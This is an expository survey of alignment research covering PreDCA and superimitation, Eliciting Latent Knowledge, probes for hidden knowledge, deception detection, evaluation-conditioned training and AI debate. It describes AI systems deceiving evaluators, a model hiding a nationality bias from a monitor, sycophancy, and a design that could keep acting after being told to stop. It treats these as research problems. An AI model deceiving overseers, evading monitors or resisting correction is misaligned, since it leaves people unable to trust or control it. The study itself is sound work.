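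Although τ is supposed to be everything except the text, the check on f and g ensures only that any text can be combined with the same τ. In the first three rows of the table, τ still contains the woman's memory of typing 1011, so anyone who knew τ could work out the original text. Requiring the text and τ to be independent across all the ways the coins could have landed would rule out those three rows and keep the last. The designers would then need a probability for each way the world could have gone, and a way to tell which of its countless details contain information about how the coins landed.

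## An AI that works out who built it and what they want

QACI locates a person through a file they once stored. The protocol that inspired it, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), has the AI look for the person directly. The AI considers many possible descriptions of the universe. In each one, it finds the agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out what they want, and takes that as its goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), Kosoy simplified the protocol and renamed it physicalist superimitation. Both versions specify what the AI should aim for but not how the AI would calculate it.

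### Which programs a world is running

Most theories of ideal agents have the AI describe the world in terms of its own actions and observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Daniel Filan how this can go wrong when someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel turns black. If the AI describes the world in pixels, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly more complicated than the hypothesis that they stay the same, so the AI takes it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because a law about particles would need a very long exception to single out one camera.

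Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, describes the universe from no particular point of view. Each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including wrong outputs. For example, it might include one possibility in which 7 × 9 is 63 and another in which it is 42. "Infra-Bayesian" means each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The AI judges each plan by its worst expected result across that set.

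A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If someone has typed it into a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine, the physical world is compatible with only one answer. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, the world is not running the calculation.

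The test can also give a partial result. Suppose the AI has no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, but knows that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, and the bridge transform gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the world is running the program. This requires real ignorance about the output. Kosoy points out that if the AI uses a single probability distribution, the transform more or less implies that every program is always running.

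The AI locates itself in the same way, by searching each hypothetical universe for its own source code. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

### How much of an agent a program is

Most of the programs that a universe runs are not agents. To find the ones that are, Kosoy measures how well a program G pursues a given utility function U:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

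A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. G* is the policy that G follows, and π is a policy picked at random. The formula uses the probability that a random policy does at least as well as G's. If there are eight equally likely policies and only G's gets the top score, that probability is 1/8, so g is 3 bits. If three other policies did equally well, the probability would be 1/2 and g would be 1 bit.

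By this measure alone, a table would score very highly as an agent, because it perfectly meets the goal of being this exact table. Suppose an exact description of the table takes a million bits. Only one random arrangement in 2^1,000,000 would do as well, so g is a million. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. To reward being this exact table, U has to contain the whole description, so K(U) is also about a million and the table's net score is about zero. A chess program might do better than all but one in 2^10,000 random policies at a goal that takes 500 bits to state, which would give it a net score of 9,500.

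The AI uses the same calculation to guess what an agent G wants. The probability that G has utility function U is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), so the probability doubles each time g − K(U) rises by one bit.

A goal's score depends heavily on how the random policies are chosen. A reader of one explanation of PreDCA worried that the AI might conclude that a person's only goal is to act exactly as their brain makes them act. Suppose a brain takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices. If a random policy tosses a coin for each choice, g is 5,000 for this goal and the net score is 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000, which might beat every sensible goal. Kosoy favours choosing policies by their simplicity, which is like writing random programs and seeing what they do. A random program matches the brain with a probability of at least about 2^−1,000, so g is at most about 1,000 and the net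 score is at most about zero.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that an agent's goals cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone, because every behaviour is ideal for some goal. Kosoy thinks the penalty for complexity largely answers this objection, but she has no proof. In support, she conjectured that ideal behaviour determines a utility function almost uniquely. That conjecture is false as she stated it, though other versions might be true. The inference is also probably exact only for a perfect agent, whose choices an AI could not improve on. For real people, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of an AI that pursues it more effectively.

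### Finding the precursors

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some other policy under which the AI's code would never have run. The programmer who wrote the pharmacy AI is a precursor, since she could have taken another job. The hospital director, who could have refused to pay for it, is also a precursor. A pharmacist who arrived in the country a week after the launch probably isn't.

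The AI never takes its goal from agents that exist only because of something it did, so it cannot create an easily satisfied agent to serve. As with QACI, the goal comes from people in the past, so the AI has no reason to change what they want.

PreDCA then sorts precursors into benign ones (humans), irrelevant ones (such as animals and earlier AIs) and malign ones, and discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. A malign precursor could be a distant agent that runs many simulations of the pharmacy AI in the hope of influencing the real one. The AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and if it decides that it probably is, it may act to please whoever runs it. In that hypothesis the simulator is a precursor, because it could have chosen not to run the simulation. Kosoy hoped to build the classifier from a rough model of the human brain, the computing power each agent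 uses, and g.

In the last step, called assistance, the AI combines the utility functions of the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses and looks for the policy that scores highest on the combination. Kosoy also suggested a vote that weights each hypothesis by its prior probability.

The definition of a precursor has trouble with the most obvious case, in which a hypothesis implies that a programmer, Ana, writes the AI. To test what would happen if she didn't, the infra-Bayesian method keeps only the possibilities in which she follows the other policy. The hypothesis contains none, so nothing is left of it, and it makes no sense to ask whether the AI exists in it. The pharmacy AI had the same problem when it was certain that it would send an alert and tried to work out what would happen if it didn't.

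Kosoy's fix is to also consider coarser versions of the hypothesis, which rule out less. In a version that leaves Ana's decision open, the AI can suppose without contradiction that she declines. To avoid picking one version by hand, Kosoy would use all of them, weight them by simplicity, suppose in each that Ana declines, and rescale what is left.

This makes the question answerable, but the answer depends on which details the coarser versions leave out. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben would gladly have written the same program. One version leaves open only what Ana does and keeps the fact that Ben spent the year on something else. If she declines to write the program, the AI never exists, so she is a precursor. Another version also leaves open what Ben does. He may then write the program in her place, so it is unclear whether Ana could have prevented the AI from existing. The simplicity weights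 determine the answer, but they were not designed to reflect who was responsible.

### Picking out the user

Many people could have prevented any given AI from existing, including the programmer's great-grandparents, so Kosoy added a way to single out the user. The AI imagines taking a random action and calculates the mutual information between that action and what another agent observes, which is the number of bits the observation reveals about the action. If the AI displays one of eight symbols at random and the pharmacist reads it, the mutual information is 3 bits. A supplier who learns only whether the symbol meant "order" gets about 0.54 bits. An agent whose observations are independent of the action gets none.

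The AI also considers how soon the other agent's response can reach it. The camera records the pharmacist's frown within a second or two of her reading the screen, while the supplier's reply takes a day. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor whose response reaches the AI soonest. The AI's cameras will never record every nerve signal in her brain, so Kosoy suggests fixing a time within which only the user could respond and then choosing the agent who shares the most information with the AI.

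The 2023 version keeps this idea and drops most of the rest. For each hypothesis, the AI lists all the agents and looks for one in a short, tight loop with its own early history. If it finds no such agent, or several, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it treats that agent as its user and infers the user's utility function from the user's past. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected score, where the score under each hypothesis comes from the utility function inferred for that hypothesis's user. Kosoy calls this superimitation because the AI pursues the user's goals much more effectively than the user could. Part of its advantage would come from faster computers.

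Designers would have to make sure the room contains only one agent. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing the insect in there with him.

### Whether a simulator could pose as the user

A published critique of PreDCA argued that a simulator could make itself the user. The simulator could watch everything the simulated AI does and respond by altering tiny details of the simulation. If it slowed the simulation down, it could respond sooner, in simulated time, than the simulated pharmacist, which would give it a tighter feedback loop with the AI than she has.

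Kosoy replied that the AI would count every agent whose loop was shorter than a set threshold. It would find two users, the simulator and the pharmacist, and discard the hypothesis. The critic then suggested that the simulator could slow the pharmacist's responses until she fell outside the threshold. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to match everything the AI can observe, or the AI's observations will refute it. If the real pharmacist reacts within two seconds, the simulated one must too. The simulator could add small delays where the AI can't see them, such as deep in her brain, but these would not be enough to push her past the threshold.

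That is a good answer if the simulation contains a complete pharmacist. Kosoy was more worried about a simulation with only a rough sketch of the pharmacist, convincing on camera but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user. Kosoy suggested letting rough sketches count as agents. Any sketch good enough to fool the AI might also have to be an agent with much the same goals as the pharmacist, but nobody has shown this.

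To deal with simulators, the 2023 version relies on the conjecture that two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Anyone who simulates the AI convincingly also has to simulate the pharmacist, since the AI is watching her. She therefore has as much reason as the AI to think that she is in the simulation. If the AI acts on that belief, it is doing what she would want given her own beliefs.

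Kosoy acknowledges several gaps in this argument. The pharmacist may not reason like a physicalist agent, and her starting beliefs may differ from the AI's. The conjecture may also hold only for agents with similar goals. In that case the argument could be circular, because the AI would already need the right goal for the conjecture to help show that it gets the right goal.

The critic also doubted that any procedure could screen out every attack, because there are so many hypotheses. Kosoy replied that some cryptographic protocols are provably secure against every attack within a model's assumptions. The comparison shows that the variety of possible attacks doesn't by itself make defence impossible. But cryptographers start from an exactly specified protocol, and Kosoy's is still informal.

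Another objection was that the bridge transform detects which programs' outputs the world contains information about, and these may differ from the programs the world is running. For example, one program might try to show that a set of axioms is consistent, while another simulates a person who gets an electric shock if the axioms are inconsistent, and reports whether the person screamed. Each output reveals the other, so a world that runs only the first program also contains information about whether the person screamed. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person would produce many other outputs along the way, and the bridge transform would find no sign of those in a world that ran only the first program.

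A harmful agent might also arise outside the hypotheses, in the procedure the AI uses to update them. Kosoy proposes that the AI use a learning algorithm that people have proved, or at least have strong reason to believe, will converge on the right hypothesis. No such algorithm exists yet for hypotheses as rich as these.

### Deference, and outcomes worse than death

Kosoy herself listed some weaknesses of PreDCA. The definition of a precursor might have serious flaws that only further mathematics would reveal, and she had no concrete plan for the classifier. She also called the design inherently incorrigible. Once the AI is confident that it knows what the pharmacist wants, it will defer to her only as far as doing so maximizes the utility function it has inferred. If she orders it to stop and it calculates that stopping would harm the patients she cares about, it may carry on.

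Kosoy doubts that corrigibility is a natural enough concept to define, and hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. But deference matters most when an AI has the wrong goal, and this AI would then defer only as far as deferring served that goal.

For several years, the framework also had trouble representing human goals. The original bridge transform could establish that a program was running but not that it wasn't. Because the AI plans for the worst case, it would have to assume that, whatever it did, a program simulating someone in agony might be running, so it would have no reason to prevent one. Kosoy therefore required the AI's goal to obey a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. This makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, although people can imagine fates worse than death.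 She called the principle the strongest objection to the framework.

Ogren sets out Kosoy's solution, a "conservative" bridge transform, which treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. An AI can then have the goal that a program not run, and act on it. The drawback is that if a hypothesis contains no information about how programs and physics are connected, the new transform leads to the confident conclusion that they are unconnected, while the old one left every possibility open.

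According to Ogren, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory. Researchers want to prove regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Without them, nobody can show that the AI would identify its user in a reasonable time, or that it would avoid irreversible mistakes before then.

Work since then has mostly been on the underlying theory. Kosoy's list of posts includes two papers from 2025, one on infra-Bayesian decision-making and one on a form of online learning. A post linked from the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* invited applications for her mentorship in January 2026. Kosoy sought money for a third researcher at her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, in a funding request titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. In it, she named physicalist superimitation as one candidate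 for a protocol that such a theory could prove safe. The request raised no money. She has also proposed renaming the protocol computational superimitation. No rigorous version of it seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### The terms that still need a definition

The phrase "H follows σ", where σ is the policy that would have prevented the AI, raises the problem of counterfactuals. Whether Ana is a precursor depends on which coarser hypotheses the AI uses to evaluate this counterfactual. Because H is a program, it is also a logical counterfactual, and the bridge transform relies on another logical counterfactual for every program it tests.

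The expression g(G | U) − K(U) is a direct attempt to solve agent detection. The designers still have to choose how to draw random policies, which programming language to measure K in, and how high a program must score to count as an agent. If the threshold is too low, a scheduling program on the pharmacist's computer might count as a second user, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis. If it is too high, the pharmacist herself might not count.

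The problem of ontology identification arises here in the domain of U, the kind of thing the utility function scores. The AI infers U from the pharmacist, so it does not need a variable labelled "the patient is well". But if U scores what she observes, the AI can satisfy it by showing her healthy charts. If U scores the programs that the universe runs, healthy charts are not enough, and the AI has to work out which of those programs make up a healthy patient. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open which kind of utility function to attribute to people.

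The mutual information between the AI's action and another agent's observations is zero exactly when the two are independent. Its value depends on the period over which the AI measures them. After a tenth of a second, only the scheduling program may have learned anything about the action, while after a day the supplier has too. The value of g also depends on whether a random policy's choices are independent of one another. Tossing a separate coin for each choice makes them independent, but picking a random program does not. In the brain example, that difference alone changed the net score from 4,000 to about zero.

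## Getting an AI to report what it knows

The pharmacy AI might predict that a plan will leave every chart looking healthy, while its calculations also imply that the plan will make patients ill. People who saw only the predicted charts would approve the plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train an AI to report such facts, a problem known as ELK. Here "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. If they could get honest answers, they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

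### The vault and its two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that runs a vault protecting a diamond. A trained model called the predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video that model scores highest.

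Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. But the predictor probably couldn't forecast what a covered camera will show without taking the cover into account somewhere in its calculations. More sensors would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding them faster than a powerful AI finds ways around them.

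Developers would instead attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that its answers stay honest in cases where people cannot tell.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables each one's probabilities depend on. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

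- The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its coordinates into one of the values that people use.
- The human simulator looks only at the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator and the simulator give identical answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they do equally well in training. When a fake diamond fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel even a few training cases, the simulator does better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

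### Richer training data

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method could produce a bad reporter. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. But a method can fail this test and still work on every AI that anyone builds.

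The builder first proposes having one person operate the vault and try to fool another. The operator then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all 100. It still reasons entirely in human concepts, but more thoroughly than any person, so it passes the training and fails only when the AI exploits physics that people don't know.

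Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants do this honestly and as well as possible. Even so, discovering some facts by training a network may cost far less than explaining them. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution that multiplied the cost of training would not count, because developers would be tempted to skip it.

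The builder can also skip the explanations and use imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt the change, operate the vault with their new understanding and label the results. The breaker answers that the most accurate picture may contain no variable for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

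Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" only for the case in which the predictor reasons in an unfamiliar network. They consider it a crucial subproblem because they ran into it every time they tried to improve the data, even when they assumed that every other part of the method worked. It is also the simplest case. In a harder case, a predictor might train a smaller model while making a prediction, and developers would have to solve the same problem again inside the predictor to learn what that model knows. In 2021, they could not say whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

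They doubt that the mismatch would be as tidy as an AI thinking about atoms while people think about objects. They worry more about models whose parts have no short description, and point out that people recognise only some of the structure inside large language models. Severe mismatches should be rarer if different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, as theories in a later section propose.

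There is some hope even in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover that code on their own, but perhaps only a few years to locate themselves in it, and the right match might then be obvious. To train a reporter, however, developers would need to specify how to recognise the right match.

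### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If the training data cannot separate the two reporters, a penalty on how a reporter works might still do so. A penalty on complexity could favor the translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. The dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets bigger, but the model of human reasoning does not, so with a large enough predictor the penalty may favor the simulator instead.

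Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker and collide. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the object's size. A simulator needs only a description of how objects behave, such as "moves diagonally", which is short however many cells are moving. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler.

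Penalising computation time works better. The translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to make its own inferences from the video. The breaker replies that the inferences needed in training may be fairly easy. There would then be a limit to the computation time the simulator needs, while looking things up would take longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that cleverly chosen, difficult training cases might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

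The builder can also penalise reporters for using results that the predictor calculates late, since it calculates the video last. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a picture, steals the diamond, and the picture later tears. The translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor calculates whether the picture will tear. The breaker imagines a more careful thief who first makes the camera permanently show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can ever find out. At that point the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that answers as soon as it has settled either question is faster than the translator but gives the wrong answer.

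Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors. It should catch the simulator, which works with any predictor that outputs a video, but spare a dictionary, which produces gibberish with any predictor other than its own. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and outputting nonsense whenever a spot check detects a different one. This takes little memory if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms.

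Finally, the builder can compare answers across similar cases. If two videos are almost the same, but tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a simulator will report it only in the first, which looks suspicious. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes up stories consistent enough to pass every check. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

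### Why feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem. It represents training with a causal influence diagram, a causal model that also includes an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. An intervention on the diagram represents a change of circumstances.

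One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it. The developers therefore have nothing to check an answer about sunshine against, so a diagram of the setup has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's score.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true diagram of the world from the diagram that represents the AI's beliefs. Let P_A be the probabilities in the AI's own diagram, and o everything it observes. Its answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if

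P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

An answer is honest if it is the AI's best guess and truthful if it is correct. A referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time is always honest, but about 1 per cent of the resulting calls are not truthful. An AI that gives the diamond a 51 per cent chance of being safe is likewise honest when it answers "safe", though the owner would probably also want to know that there is a 49 per cent chance it isn't.

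If an AI is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its answers are honest exactly when they are correct. Developers might therefore hope to make it honest by rewarding correct answers. In practice, they reward answers that match an evaluator's judgement, which Friedl and colleagues add to the diagram as a variable E. The AI scores 1 if its answer equals E and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the evaluator is wrong in one case out of ten. If the errors are random, the AI still does best by giving its own best guess. But if they all happen when someone has put a picture in front of the camera, and the AI can detect the picture, it scores higher by answering "safe" in those cases. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable, and prove that when an evaluator makes them in training, every AI with the best possible score is dishonest.

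The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator.

1. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers achieve both goals.
2. An AI that always tries to match the evaluator, and does so perfectly, therefore gets the highest possible score in training.
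3. If the training method has no preference among AIs with the highest score, it may produce this one.
4. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong. This AI then gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess, so it is not honest.

For example, an AI might learn to check computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are correct. It could learn to predict whether code works or whether the engineer would say that it works. These predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

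Friedl and colleagues conclude that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, since any system that learns from limited examples could have learned something else that fits them, and many of these systems generalise well anyway. The important assumption is in step 3. Real training favours some networks over others, including simpler ones, and the theorem would not apply if a builder could prove that training favours the translator. The penalties in the previous section were attempts to make training favour the translator, and the Game of Life example is a reason not to rely on simplicity to do so.

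The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers use the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The choice between translator and simulator is therefore a problem even for an AI that shares all our concepts. When the concepts differ, even defining honesty is hard, because the AI's beliefs may not include a probability for Y. Friedl and colleagues leave this case to future work.

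They also do not rule out methods that use an AI's internal activity as well as its answers, and they suggest interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, as a source of feedback. They say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI, although its designers plan to train it to explain data rather than to match an evaluator.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

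To test such methods, researchers need a model whose answers leave out information it holds internally. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to give wrong answers, and the right ones could still be recovered from the models' internal activity. A common way to recover them is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. The weights are chosen to separate true statements from false ones in labelled examples.

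*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested quirky versions of two Llama 3 models on 1,200 factual questions. A linear probe recovered the right answer 71.3 per cent of the time from the 8-billion-parameter model and 75.6 per cent from the 70-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method finds internal features that are more active for the right answer than for wrong ones, checks that strengthening them makes the right answer more probable, and then strengthens them. It recovered the right answer 83.1 and 87.4 per cent of the time, respectively.

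As Park and colleagues describe it, the method needs the right answer as an input, so its scores are no evidence that it could reveal something the researchers didn't already know. The paper's summary also gives an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent across all tests, but the individual results average 83.4 per cent.

The impossibility theorem does not strictly apply to probes, because they use more than a model's behaviour, but they can run into the same ambiguity. If people label the training examples and get every one right, the probe may learn to detect either what is true or what people believe, since both fit the labels. Quirky models make the distinction easier to test, because researchers know the right answers even where the model gives wrong ones, but researchers can't run this test on facts that nobody can check.

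*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody can properly test a deception detector yet, because there are too few examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A bluffing poker player does this, but an opossum playing dead is only following an instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may also be responding automatically, without trying to cause a false belief.

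Even a realistic example can be hard to label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which training rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities when it summarised loan applications. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing that way. When researchers tell a model to play a liar, its false statements are hard to label too, because it may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest.

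Researchers can test for deceptive intent by changing the situation. Suppose a dog whines at the door because it wants to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and is not thinking about the owner's beliefs. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI, in which researchers vary what a model believes and watch how its behaviour changes. They also consider easier substitutes, such as detecting false statements instead of deceptive intent, or using a model's written reasoning to label its behaviour. They expect these to help but to face much the same problems.

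### Training with descriptions of the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes using only feedback on behaviour, but telling the model how good the feedback is. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen, and hope that the model behaves as if that evaluator were judging it.

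In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s represented how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model was given a description that included its value. When then told that s was 0, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without descriptions and 47.6 per cent for models trained with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. These figures are averages over nine training runs, of which six responded strongly to the descriptions and three stayed about as sycophantic as before.

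The test was easier than ELK in an important respect, because part of the model's training already rewarded the right behaviour. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by correcting the user than by agreeing. In ELK's vault, developers would have to describe an evaluator who can see through tricks that fool every real evaluator, and no training example could show what that evaluator would reward.

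Harris and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant, and then asked the model for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 64.8 per cent of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained on the same articles without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0 per cent, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop. The judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have influenced its ratings.

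None of these experiments tests a real difference in ontology. Humans already have concepts for arithmetic, general knowledge and political slant, and the models learned about them largely from human writing. A proper test would need a model that predicts well using variables its evaluators lack, and experimenters who know the right answers even though the evaluators don't. The Game of Life could provide both, but Christiano and colleagues used it only in a theoretical argument.

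### What an honest answer takes for granted

Defining what an AI "knows" raises the problem of counterfactuals. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition, but they list signs that an AI knows a fact Z. One is that different outputs would have been best for the AI if Z "had been different". Suppose the diamond is in the vault and the predictor correctly forecasts a video of it. If the diamond had been missing and nothing else had changed, the video would have shown an empty pedestal, so the best forecast would have been different. But if the diamond had been missing for the most likely reason, a thief who left a fake, the video would have looked the same. By this sign, a reporter that wrongly answers "gone" is hiding knowledge under the first counterfactual but not under the second, so the choice of counterfactual can decide whether developers keep the reporter.

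Christiano and colleagues' plan for using the answers needs counterfactuals too. People would ask about their possible future selves, choose the one they most trust to make decisions, and let that person choose the next. An advertiser might manipulate one of these future selves into devoting their life to paperclips without anyone being able to detect it. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues would compare that person with the people they might have become after seeing other advertisements. They say that specifying these alternatives may remain an open problem even if someone solves ELK.

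Defining P_A requires agent detection, because someone has to decide whose beliefs it represents. If a language model plays a con man who says that the diamond is safe, the statement is a lie if the agent is the con man, but perhaps only fiction if the agent is the model. Only a detector trained on the first label would flag the statement. The same question arises when a predictor trains a smaller model inside itself, because it is unclear whether the predictor's beliefs include what the smaller model has learned.

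In ontology identification, Y is the variable that a question refers to. Christiano and colleagues' code for the Game of Life includes a function called convert_pattern that returns the cells that make up each object, but its body is only a comment. Someone could write the function for the Game of Life, because people know the patterns. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for "diamond" in a large trained network. Christiano and colleagues ask only questions with clear answers, which excludes borderline cases such as a diamond whose atoms someone replaces one at a time over many years. This avoids some disputes about what counts as the same diamond, but they still have to identify what represents the diamond in the network.

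An evaluator's occasional mistakes do no harm if, given the truth, they are independent of everything the AI observes, because the AI then can't learn to predict them. Whether they count as independent depends on which variables the developers consider. If a picture in front of the camera fools the evaluator, the errors may look random to someone who sees only the videos, but an AI that can detect the picture can predict every one of them.

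## AI systems that check one another

An evaluator who cannot tell whether an answer is right could ask another AI to look for mistakes in it. Confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it. A pharmacist might not notice that two of the forty drugs in an order interact badly, but once an AI names the pair, she can look it up in a minute. Many alignment proposals rely on this. Some have two AIs argue in front of a judge, while others have a panel of models review each piece of work. Neither arrangement helps if the AIs all make the same mistakes or agree to hide them.

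### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to compete. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. In the paper's example, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person has to judge only the last point in dispute. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues called an empirical question.

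"AI safety via debate" also showed that a limited judge could, in principle, settle questions it could not answer alone. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. An opposing AI picks out that half, and the two repeat the process on it. After a hundred halvings the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, debates of this kind can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take exponentially long.

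That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters face the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one of them can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither can find the false one, even if both know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim. The AI that made the argument must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If it can't find the flaw in its own argument either, it loses. Some correct arguments also lose, because their conclusions are too sensitive to the exact probabilities.

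*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules for the same class of questions. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical method if most published papers on it are sound and support it. A proposer says that two thirds of them do. If the method in fact fails this test, at most half of the papers are sound and support it, so the proposer has wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the proposer's two thirds therefore finds a wrongly counted paper with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. But if the proposer relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single wrongly counted paper could remove the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let the critic win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

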